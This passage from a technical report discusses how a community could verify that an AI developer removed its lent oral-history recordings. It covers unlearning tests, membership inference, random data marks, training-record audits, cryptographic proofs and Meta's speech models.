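In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues note that memorisation varies from one example to another and that average accuracy can miss what remains. Suppose an edited model recites 12 of the 1,200 transcript sequences perfectly and none of the rest. Its average recitation score is only 1%, but the 12 might be the songs with refrains, which singers repeat and other people are most likely to have posted elsewhere. A community with one secret song needs the score for that song.

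Both benchmarks include a retrained reference model, but they compare the edited model with it only immediately after the edit. Compressing both models, or training both a little further, would have revealed many of these failures at the start. Membership inference is not a substitute for these tests. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that relearning raised the membership inference score above the original model's, even in the network that large steps had permanently ruined.

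Many papers also treat a lower score on the forget set as better, which rewards methods that score far below the retrained reference, as NPO with a retain term did on the news articles. Unusually low scores can reveal that someone edited the model, and roughly what they removed. For example, a model that writes fluently about every ceremony in a region except one would draw attention to that ceremony.

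*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) instead judges methods by their distance from the retrained model. Its own method, SHIFT, came within 0.019 of that model on average, 3.7 times closer than NPO. On the MUSE news articles, the methods that pushed recitation below the retrained model's level also badly damaged the knowledge they should have kept, while SHIFT retained 97% of it. Matching the retrained model is probably the right target for withdrawal, because a model that does so neither recites too much nor reveals that data was removed.

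### Models that never saw the data

Models never trained on a subject behave quite differently from edited models under the same tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents about areas of biology that could be misused. The strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

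They compared these models with unfiltered ones that had safeguards added after training. Like RMU, the safeguards scramble the model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. The two approaches did about equally well on ordinary tests. The safeguards were better at preventing correct multiple-choice answers, and filtering worked better when the model had to complete a sentence.

The safeguards quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models knew no more about the subject after the same training than before. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times as much as the safeguards could. That many tokens is 60 times the length of the lent transcripts.

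This resistance has limits. Filtered models could answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a developer that kept the transcripts in a document store would undo much of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that someone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more, though they expect good training text to be harder to find. It should be harder still to find for a language with few written texts.

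Their filter removed a whole subject, no matter who had written about it, which is much more than a withdrawal would normally remove. A model retrained without the lent recordings but with the neighbours' stories might relearn the shared language quickly, even if the developer had not cheated. Relearning tests should therefore focus on details found only in the recordings, such as the name of a storyteller's grandfather, rather than on general fluency.

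### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer could object that most of these experiments require access it does not give outsiders. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders cannot compress it, read its activations or change its weights directly. They can still reword their questions, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which makes relearning possible. But a developer can refuse customers who want to fine-tune, and watch for repeated attempts to extract a story. A community that mainly fears exposure may find the risk from a well-run hosted model acceptable, even if the model fails a relearning test.

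This defence weakens if the developer keeps changing the model. Compressing the weights to save money, or later fine-tuning them to make the model more polite, could reverse an edit that worked when it was tested. The community should ask for tests of the version that users get, and for new tests whenever that version changes.

An open-weight model has no such protection, because anyone can do to it what the researchers did. Better editing methods help, but a model that resists one test may still fail another. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that compression, adversarial prompts and worked examples all failed to restore the models that had lost nearly all their accuracy, but further training restored most of them. Of the editing methods described so far, distillation into a partly fresh network has the best evidence of resisting relearning, though only from very small models. Even a fully resistant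 model would not help a community that objects to the use itself.

### What a pass would mean for the lent recordings

Suppose the developer edits its model and reports that the model recites none of the transcripts, even after compression to 4 bits and further training on a neighbouring community's stories. The developer can then claim only that this version does not recite the transcripts under those conditions. To show that the model behaves as if it had never trained on them, the developer would have to compare it with a retrained reference model, and it chose editing to avoid the cost of making one. It could instead test the editing method on two small models, one trained with the transcripts and one without. That would be useful evidence, although methods have often behaved differently on a new dataset.

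The developer should also run every test on the unedited model. That model may never have reproduced the transcripts either, in which case passing the test would not show that the edit had any effect.

The number of attempts matters too. If testers try 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and none produces a transcript, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts would. Users could still succeed up to about 3,000 times in a million similar prompts. The result also doesn't cover prompts in another language or from someone who already knows part of what the transcript contains.

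A pass also covers only the weights tested, not older checkpoints, derived models or the document stores that applications search. In their survey, Xu and colleagues propose a strict rule under which a failed check on anything the request covers rules out a pass, and a missing check leaves the claim unsupported. Under that rule, a developer that tested only its main model could not claim to have removed the recordings from its products.

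A failed test can be more conclusive than a passed one. If the edited model is trained on unrelated text and then gives the name of a storyteller's grandfather who appears only in the withdrawn transcripts, the community can tell that the edit did not remove everything, even without a retrained model for comparison.

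## What would count as proof of removal

The strength of a developer's evidence of removal depends on who checks it, what access they have, and which claim they are checking. A community member using the public product can find out whether the model recites a story, but not whether the developer deleted a backup. An auditor can look for the backup, but she can't infer what the model learned from its absence.

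| Who checks | Access | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Community member | The public product | Whether the model recites or retells a story |
| Outside researcher | The model's token probabilities, or downloaded weights | Whether the model finds the transcripts unusually predictable |
| Auditor | Training files, logs, old and new weights | Whether a recorded training run used the transcripts |
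| Regulator | The same, plus the power to demand documents and punish false statements | Whether the developer's account of its files and models is complete, at least in part |

### Why a negative test proves so little

A test can show that a model still draws on the transcripts, but a negative result does not show that they are gone. Suppose a test detects the transcripts in 30% of the models that trained on them and gives a false alarm for one in a million models that did not. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely that the transcripts are still in the model can be almost certain of it after a positive result. After a negative result, the probability only falls to 41%, because the test would usually miss the transcripts even if they were there.

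A test that finds no trace of the withdrawn data is weaker evidence than one that finds some, and the developer's interests widen this gap. The developer controls the answers that outsiders get from a hosted model, so it could produce a negative result by blocking the relevant questions. It benefits from a negative result and has no reason to fake a positive one.

A positive result does not prove that the developer lied. When Liu and colleagues deleted memorised passages and retrained, the new model could still complete many of them because it had learned from near-duplicates. A positive result for the transcripts may likewise come from a blogger's copy that the developer never found. The model would then still retain the transcripts, even if the developer did everything it said it did.

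### Membership inference

Membership inference usually relies on the loss, which tends to be lower for text that a model has trained on. It is hard to set a threshold, because repetitive text, such as a prayer with a refrain, has a low loss even in models that haven't trained on it. The strongest methods train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the tested model resembles.

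In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well membership inference can identify texts in a model's training data. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher membership score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained on each text once, with the usual ratio of data to weights, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest, with 1 billion.

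The transcripts could be easier to detect than these web pages if the developer trained on them several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. But they used 20 training tokens per weight, while a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has more than 200. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the signal from each item weakens as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions.

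Few outsiders could run the strong version of the test. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per test. For a model of this size, that many would cost $1.1 billion, at nearly $9 million each. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), an auditor usually has one deployed model and cannot train any others.

A weak signal from each text matters less when there are many texts. An AUC of 0.553 corresponds to a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. Averaged over the 1,200 transcript sequences, that shift would be 6.5 times the standard error if the sequences were independent. But the calculation only works if someone knows what the average would have been for a model that never saw the transcripts.

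Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot prove a model was trained on particular data. To accuse a developer fairly, the community must say how often its test would flag a model trained without the transcripts. Measuring this false positive rate would require training the model repeatedly without them, and nobody outside the company can do that even once. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as comparing the disputed text with text written after the model's training ended. But later text deals with later events, so it may be less predictable to the model even if the disputed text was never used in training.

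Comparing published text with unpublished drafts also fails, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on encyclopedias and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne". Similarly, if the lending community compared a lent story with one it had kept at home, the lent story might be more predictable because a visitor had retold it on a blog, or because the archive had asked for the best-known stories.

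The argument is convincing when outsiders test for text that is already public, but it does not apply to the developer, which could train the missing models, at least at a small scale.

### Random marks placed beforehand

A community can solve the baseline problem if it prepares before publishing or lending anything. It makes two variants of each of 20 documents, differing in a detail that does not matter. For each document, it tosses a coin to decide which variant to publish and keeps the other secret. Later it checks which variant in each pair the model assigns a higher probability to.

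If the model has never seen any copy of the documents, its preferences cannot depend on the coin tosses. It then prefers the published variant of each document with probability one half, and all 20 published variants with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. It doesn't matter if the model likes one variant better for its own sake, because the coin was equally likely to pick either. A less perfect result also counts as evidence, since a model that never saw the documents would prefer 18 or more of the published variants only about once in 5,000 tests.

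Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that if someone picks the published version at random from $N$ possibilities, and the model ranks it among its top $k$, the false positive rate is at most $k/N$. Here the published version ranks first among $2^{20}$ possible combinations of variants, so the rate is at most $1/2^{20}$. The bound holds only if the choice of version did not affect the model's other training data, so the mark must be something nobody would discuss or imitate. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) proposed the same kind of random change as a test for copyright holders.

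Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, show that marks can work where ordinary membership inference does not. They had a language model rewrite four sets of test questions several times, using a different secret key each time to influence its choice of words. They published one version of each set and kept the others private. They then continued training a model with 1 billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens that included the published versions once, with each set making up less than 0.001% of the data. If the model had not seen the published versions, the probability of results this strong would have been between 7 in a million and 7 in 10,000, depending on the set. Ordinary membership inference did no better than guessing on the same model. The test also raised no false alarms for similar questions marked with the same keys but kept out of training. *Perturb Your Data*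 (2025) also reports no false alarms when its own marks were tested on models that had not seen them.

The transcripts' share of the corpus would be about 30 times smaller than that of those test sets, but they contain at least 75 times as much text. The larger obstacle is that few language models could rewrite stories in the community's language, and elders may not want a program to change their words. A random catalogue number could be added to each transcript without changing the stories, much like the nine-digit identifier that Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest for news articles. However, a developer's data cleaning might remove it.

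The community could also avoid marks by pairing similar stories and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to lend. The one-in-a-million calculation would still hold, provided that lending a story did not lead others to retell it. Paired stories would differ much more than two variants of one story, so the community would need more pairs to detect anything.

None of this helps with recordings that are already circulating. Nobody tossed a coin before the archive lent the 300 hours, and a mark added today will not appear in copies made three years ago. The community could still mark whatever it lends next to find out whether a developer trains on new material without permission, but it would need access to token probabilities, which many hosted products do not provide.

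Even for a community with marks, they offer only limited proof of removal. If the old model prefers all 20 published variants and the new one prefers 11, that is encouraging, and much better evidence than the new model's result alone. But a developer that knew the marks could have trained the model to ignore those details and left the rest of the transcripts' influence in place. The community should therefore keep some of its pairs secret until the test.

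### The same weights from different data

An auditor cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether a given item was in its training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can produce the same weights with or without the item.

The reason is the averaging in each training step. A transcript and a page of tax advice might together raise one weight by half a unit, and so might a recipe and a football report. Matching every weight at once is far harder, but large batches make it easier because their averages differ less. If single items' updates have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, then for a batch of $b$ items

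$$\Pr(\text{the update is at least } \varepsilon \text{ from the overall average}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With large enough batches, two batches that share no items will almost always produce nearly the same update.

Thudi and colleagues tested whether they could imitate a training step without using one of its images, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For steps that had used a certain image, they tried random batches without it and kept the batch that produced the closest weights. With batches of 1,000, the distance between the original and imitated weights was around one millionth. A developer could in principle do this for every step that used the transcripts. It would leave the model unchanged and hand over a false training record that contains no transcripts but seems to lead to exactly those weights.

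Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an auditor has to check the procedure. The (ε, δ) definition meets this condition because it describes a procedure, but an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the developer followed it. The weights can still provide strong evidence that data is present. If a model reproduces an unpublished transcript, it was almost certainly trained on that transcript, even though other data could in theory have produced the same weights.

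An auditor can test whether a developer's training record is false by repeating a recorded step and comparing the result with the recorded weights. Some difference is normal, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise for several types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models. Known forging methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerates no more than the normal noise will catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that data capable of forging a given step is rare, though its bounds do not cover a forger who spreads the deception over several steps. For now, the risk of forgery seems to justify strict checks, but not giving up on training records.

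### Records of the training run

A useful training record contains the data used in each step, the settings, and states of the model saved during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a data trust could check such a record. The trust first tests whether the initial weights are random, since otherwise the developer could have started from a model already trained on the withdrawn data. It then picks some of the saved states, retrains from each one with the recorded data, and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next saved state.

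Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, but repeating a sample may be enough. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, which divides a run of 1.1 million steps into 4,400 segments. If transcripts appeared at random in 1,200 steps, they would affect about 1,050 segments. If the developer hid the transcripts by replacing them in the training record, an auditor who repeated 44 random segments, 1% of the run, would miss every falsified segment only about six times in a million, as long as each falsified segment fails the comparison. At $2 per GPU-hour, this audit would cost about $88,000. If a secret song appeared in only one segment, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time.

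The developer would have to keep every checkpoint, which means about 600 terabytes for the weights alone. It would also have to show the auditor its training data, and many companies would refuse. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest a less demanding check, which relies on models being temporarily better at predicting data they have just trained on. This can confirm that the recorded data was used in training. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that it is poor at detecting undeclared data, which is what the lending community would worry about.

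Liu and Sharma propose that the developer run a recording program during training. For every step, the program stores a fingerprint of the data and a compressed summary of the weights before and after, then signs the entry. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps while training continues. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. At the same ratio, a training run for a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $1.7 million more.

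Anyone can then ask whether a text was in the recorded data. But unless the developer discloses its training data and procedure, the method does not protect against a false claim that a text was left out. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot take apart or imitate scrambled software running on the developer's own machines. Fingerprints match wording, so a search for a transcript would not find its English translation.

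### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show an auditor that a computation had a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the weights. Each commitment is a short code computed from the data it covers, which prevents the developer from swapping that data later. The developer could then prove that a stated training procedure, applied to the committed dataset, produced the committed weights. To show that the withdrawn transcripts were absent from training, the developer would also have to prove that the dataset does not contain them.

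Proving training this way is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards. Even at that speed, proving 1.1 million steps would take 31 years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the time to 17 to 31 seconds per step by proving only the training of adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. A laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. This method could suit a speech recogniser that a developer adapts to one community's language, but the proof would not cover the pretrained model.

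A valid proof of the computation also doesn't rule out forging. A developer could choose replacement batches that imitate the effect of the transcripts, train on them, and truthfully prove that it did. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers defences against two known ways of finding such batches. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. If the seed also determines which items go into each batch, the developer can't choose the batches later.

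The method of Liang and colleagues is much faster because it leaves out the training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the committed model has on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. The proof does not directly show which data the developer used. But the method would be useful with random marks, because the community could test 20 pairs in about an hour and a half and know that the developer had not substituted another model for the test. The community would still need evidence that the committed model is the one customers use.

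### Trusted hardware and inspection

Some chips have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip can sign a statement of which program ran there on which files, using a key that the manufacturer installed. Nvidia has offered this protection on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. This method is much faster than a cryptographic proof because the chip simply does the training, but the community has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the key, as researchers have done with earlier Intel processors. The signature covers only files that went through the protected area, and someone still has to search those files for the transcripts.

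An auditor can also visit the developer, search its storage, read its job records and question its engineers. This works for a model of any size, and it can reveal things that no mathematical proof would, such as a second copy of the corpus in another team's folder. Some claims are easy to check this way. For example, a developer that retrained a large model should have records of the computing time and matching electricity bills. But auditors depend on what the developer shows them, which is why sworn statements like those in the FTC's orders matter.

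| Evidence | What it can prove | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a logged run | The recorded data leads to the recorded weights | 1% of a run for a sample, all of it for certainty | 2.8 billion weights, on one GPU |
| Signed training record | Which data the recorded run used | Up to 19% more training time | 2 billion weights |
| Cryptographic proof of training | A stated procedure and dataset produced the weights | From 17 seconds to 15 minutes per step | Small networks and adapters |
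| Cryptographic proof of loss | How well a fixed model predicts chosen text | About two minutes per text | 13 billion weights |
| Trusted hardware | Which program ran on which files | Suitable chips and some loss of speed | No limit in principle |
| Inspection | What the developer's storage and records contain | Weeks of expert time | No limit in principle |

### Audits that compare the old and new models

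Two papers of November 2026 look for evidence in the difference between the original model and the edited one. Tiwary and colleagues have the provider compute, for each text of $n$ tokens,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the edit made every token of a transcript 20 times less likely, $G$ is about 3, and if it left other text alone, $G$ is zero there. The provider passes the audit if $G$ clearly separates the withdrawn texts from the retained ones.

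When an edit does not produce a clear separation, Tiwary and colleagues train the edited model further until $G$ for the withdrawn texts approaches a target of 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. With the full procedure, the average audit score on the MUSE news articles rose from 0.85 to 0.99, where 0.5 means no separation. A high score may therefore show only that the provider trained its model to get one. The score also describes the edited model, while their sampler uses the original model to write the answers. The lending community could receive a nearly perfect audit report, computed by the developer, about a product that still uses a model trained on its recordings.

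*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) finds that providers can mislead verifiers that rely on a model's outputs, and proposes comparing the model's internal representations before and after unlearning instead. The paper tests this method on image classifiers, not language models, and the method assumes that the audited model is the one in service. A developer would also have to keep the old model until the audit was over.

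### Minimum evidence for the lent recordings

The lending community cannot use random marks, and no cryptographic proof yet covers the pretraining of a large model. It can still ask for a good deal. The checks should be in the hands of someone the community chooses and the developer accepts, with access to files and logs as well as the product. At a minimum, the evidence should include:

1. A signed inventory of every file, model and document store that contained the recordings or came from them, and of everyone who received a copy.
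2. An inspection of the developer's storage and backups, including a search for reposts and translations. For secret songs, the community can supply fingerprints instead of the words, though these will miss altered copies.
3. If the developer says it retrained, a record of the new run from random initial weights, with the full list of data. The auditor should repeat a random 1% of it, plus any segments that look suspicious.
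4. If the developer edited the model instead, recovery tests on both the old and the edited version, and a trial of the same method on a pair of small models. The developer should call the result approximate.
5. Proof that the model the auditor examined is the one customers use, with a new check whenever it changes.

If an auditor inspects a retrained model's training records and does not find the transcripts, that would be strong evidence that the recorded run did not use them in any form the auditor could recognise. The evidence for an edited model would be much weaker, because such a model has no training history without the transcripts to inspect. If the developer has no usable training records and will not retrain, the auditor can report on the files and the model's behaviour, but should not certify that the recordings' influence is gone.

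No proof covers undisclosed copies. A complete record of one training run does not rule out a second, unrecorded run, and a search of the developer's servers won't find a disk that a former employee took home. Other companies that received the data may confirm that they deleted it, but Xu and colleagues do not accept such a confirmation as verified removal in their survey. They want known places that nobody could check listed as unfinished obligations, and gaps in the data's history listed separately. In its final statement to the community, the developer should therefore name the copies it could not trace and commit to act if one turns up.

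## Where training makes removal impossible

When a developer tells a community that it "cannot" remove the community's recordings, it may mean that no method could do it, that a method exists but costs more than the developer will pay, or that the developer lacks the records it would need to begin. The community should find out which, because it can bargain over costs and insist on better records next time, but bargaining won't help if no method could remove the recordings.

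### Recordings that nobody can find

Retraining without the recordings requires finding them in the training data, but preparing speech for training changes the files a lot. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra et al., 2023) describes how researchers at Meta prepared recordings for their Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) models. They converted every file to a single channel and a standard sampling rate, put the text into lower case and stripped its punctuation. They then cut chapters of up to 43 minutes into verses of about 12 seconds. Where a recording had no transcript, they cut the speech at random into pieces of 5.5 to 30 seconds. Cut into 12-second verses, the 300 lent hours would become about 90,000 clips, and none would have the same fingerprint as a file in the archive. The clips could still be traced if someone had kept a list linking each one to its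 tape.

Language labels are of limited help because some recordings lack them and some labels are wrong. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's later system for automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text. Its pretraining used 3.84 million hours of speech in 1,239 languages, plus 460,000 hours in which nobody had identified the language. When speakers checked small samples of newly commissioned recordings in 206 languages, they found wrong language codes in 20 of those languages.

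Copies may also exist under other names. Keren and colleagues mention that another group has reproduced the untranscribed part of the MMS data, and that an earlier project built a dataset for about 700 languages from similar sources. A developer could delete the MMS data and still have many of the same voices in another dataset.

Some of the missing records can be recovered. The developer could run a language identification model over the unlabelled hours and compare the voices it finds with the archive's originals. This would take computing time, and the community would have to permit yet another use of its speech, because the developer would be making voice profiles of its members. The developer could also leave out all the unlabelled speech, about 11% of the total in Meta's case, and retrain on the rest. A developer with missing records can therefore often solve the problem by spending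 more money and by removing more data than the community asked for. But this does not work for translations and retellings that no search would recognise, and the developer would not know how many it had missed.

### Training in stages

Suppose the developer does have a complete forget set and wants to edit the model instead of retraining it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether "local" methods can make a model match the retrained reference model without information about the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, and include gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term.

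Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model multiplies each feature of an item by a weight and adds up the results. The model has more weights than training items, so many different settings of the weights fit the data well. Training has two stages. The model first fits dataset $A$, which gives weights $\theta_A$, and then fits dataset $B$ while paying a penalty for moving away from them:

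$$L(\theta) = \lVert X_B\theta - y_B \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_A \rVert^2$$

Here $X_B$ contains the features, $y_B$ contains the right answers, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second model trains on $B$ first and then on $A$. Both models train on the same data, but the penalty keeps them close to different starting points, so their final weights differ slightly.

Now apply gradient ascent to both models, with the same forget set of $k$ items. Each step is

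$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^{\top}\left(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\right)$$

If one writes this out for both models and subtracts, the right answers $y_U$ cancel. The difference between the two sets of weights, $\Delta$, then follows

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^{\top}X_U\right)^{t} \Delta_0$$

Each step multiplies the difference by more than one in directions that affect the model's predictions on the forget set, and leaves it unchanged in all other directions. The growth compounds. With a factor of 1.1 per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.026 after ten steps, 1.2 after 50 and 138 after 100.

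Yu and colleagues prove that the same happens to predictions. After enough steps, the average squared gap $d_t$ between the two models' predictions on test data satisfies

$$d_t \ge c\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $c$ and $\rho$ are positive and do not depend on the number of steps $t$. The retrained reference model makes only one set of predictions. Once the edited models are more than twice the permitted error apart, at most one of them can be close enough to it.

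The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests in two respects. First, gradient ascent on this model also makes errors on the forget set grow exponentially, so nobody would run it for long. Second, the theorem uses the same target for both models. If the order of training changes the original models, it presumably changes the retrained ones too, and a developer would compare its edited model with one retrained in its own model's original order. A method that ignores the order has no particular reason to match either retrained model, but the theorem does not prove that it must miss both.

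The experiments deal with the first of these objections by editing for only a short time. Yu and colleagues took five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on four datasets:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- the 4,000 TOFU questions about invented authors
- 8,000 mathematics problems
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, all beginning "Sorry, I cannot assist you".

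The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three always came in the same order. Every model then went through one pass of editing to forget the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or a simpler version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model. The table gives some results for gradient ascent. The forgetting score is the fall in the average log probability of the refusals.

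| When the model learned the refusals | Forgetting, Llama 8B | Forgetting, Qwen 14B | Change in maths accuracy, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 points |

The same edit lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by more than 20 percentage points in one version of the Qwen model and slightly raised it in another. In the last row, it made refusals more likely. The effect on mathematics also varied by over 20 points for the Llama model with 13 billion weights, but accuracy rose in every order, perhaps because the model had been refusing ordinary questions before the edit.

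In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in training. Saving the lent recordings for the end of training makes retraining take much less compute, but if the pattern holds for them, it also makes them the hardest data to edit out.

Training order also affected whether the model forgot a reworded version of the targeted answer. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on three answers to each of 40 unsafe questions: a refusal and two compliant answers in different words. They tried all six orders, then used gradient ascent on one of the compliant wordings. In four orders the model forgot only that wording, and in the other two it forgot both. Whether an edit that removes a story's original wording also removes a paraphrase may therefore depend on which the model learned first.

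These results do not cover methods that also use the retain set, methods that change the training beforehand, such as sharding, or methods with certificates. This excludes much of what developers do, since they usually add a retain term. The experiments also compare edited models only with each other, so they show that the outcomes differ but not how far each is from the target, a retrained model.

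Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: it works without knowing the training history, it matches retraining, and it uses only the forget set. Someone who has only a downloaded open-weight model and the transcripts needs all three, so exact removal is impossible in principle for that person. The developer has the retain set and should know its own training history, so training in stages only increases the computation it needs for removal.

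### Models made from other models

Retraining a model does not change the models already derived from it. In the MMS family, a single model pretrained on 491,000 hours of speech is the basis for both the speech recogniser and the language identifier. To remove a recording from all of them, Meta would have to retrain the first model and then fine-tune the others again. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so within one company the obstacle is cost, provided someone has a list of the derived models.

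Some derived models are easy to overlook because they are used to prepare data. Pratap and colleagues made a first attempt at matching their recordings to text, trained an alignment model partly on the result, and used that model to match all the recordings again. For each language, they then trained a recogniser on half the data to decide which clips in the other half were good enough to keep. Meta also released the alignment model so that others could build datasets with it. If the lent recordings had been used to train such a model, they would have slightly affected where it cut other people's recordings. Few communities would object to that, but it means the retain set may depend on the forget set, which the usual definition of unlearning does not allow for.

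This dependence becomes serious with synthetic text. Suppose the developer has its model write a billion tokens of practice conversations in the community's language and trains a second model on them. The second model has never processed a transcript, but if the first model learned most of the language from the transcripts, they influenced nearly every sentence in the practice conversations. Searching those conversations for the transcripts would find nothing, because the sentences are new.

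The developer can deal with this by discarding everything the first model wrote, retraining that model, and using the retrained version to write new training text for the second. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 100 GPU-hours to generate a billion tokens, and probably several times that in practice because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Both figures are far below the 4.4 million GPU-hours needed to retrain the first model. The method only works if the developer has labelled its synthetic text with the model that wrote it.

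Outside the company, such labels rarely exist. Users post a model's answers on websites, crawlers collect them, and other developers train on the result. Nobody can trace most of these pages to a particular model version, and the first developer has no authority over the other developers. The recordings' influence probably weakens with each generation of models, though a distinctive name or phrase could pass through all of them unchanged.

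### Meta's speech models

Meta trained its open-weight MMS models on people's voices without the speakers' permission. Most of the transcribed speech it collected for them consists of people reading the New Testament aloud. Pratap and colleagues took the readings from three online sources, including the audio Bible provider Faith Comes By Hearing, and obtained audio and matching text in 1,107 languages. Meta's *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* (2023) gives an average of 32 hours per language. Bible stories, songs and other religious recordings without transcripts helped to extend language identification to 4,017 languages.

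Meta released the models, which can transcribe speech and read text aloud in all 1,107 languages, on 22 May 2023. In a post quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Ho hum* (2023), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that the code and models were available under the CC BY-NC 4.0 licence. This licence lets anyone use and share them for non-commercial purposes if they give attribution.

Most of the recordings have a single reader, which is a weakness for speech recognition but an advantage for speech synthesis. The team chose one recording per language or dialect to avoid mixing voices, so the synthesiser will often sound like one identifiable person.

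The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine object that Meta used scraped recordings to build synthesisers for four Indigenous languages of Canada, apparently against the provider's terms. They say that Meta released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used, and that open licences make the harm worse by letting anyone reuse the data. They also point out that the Meta researchers, by their own account, consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand. The researchers did consult Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning, but this does not address the objection, which concerns the people who read the text aloud. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*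 reports similar opposition to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

Meta does not seem to have replied directly, but it has changed how it collects some of its data. *Meta Adds Indigenous Languages to Speech and Translation AI* (Parisi, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Meta started a programme with UNESCO for partners who could contribute more than ten hours of transcribed speech. For the system released that November, local organisations recruited and paid native speakers, who could skip any question they disliked.

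Keren and colleagues also defend this kind of work in general. They accept that outsiders can take language data and give nothing useful back. But they argue that leaving a language out also does harm, because its oral archives stay unsearchable and its younger speakers may switch to languages with better tools. They think open release lets communities adapt the models themselves.

This is a good case for working with people who want to take part. It does much less for the readers of 2023, since people who join a later programme cannot consent for them. Keren and colleagues gave lower priority to languages that MMS already covered, so those languages were less likely to get new recordings made with consent. A paid speaker who later has second thoughts will face the same difficulty as the earlier readers, because Meta publishes the commissioned recordings as well as the models.

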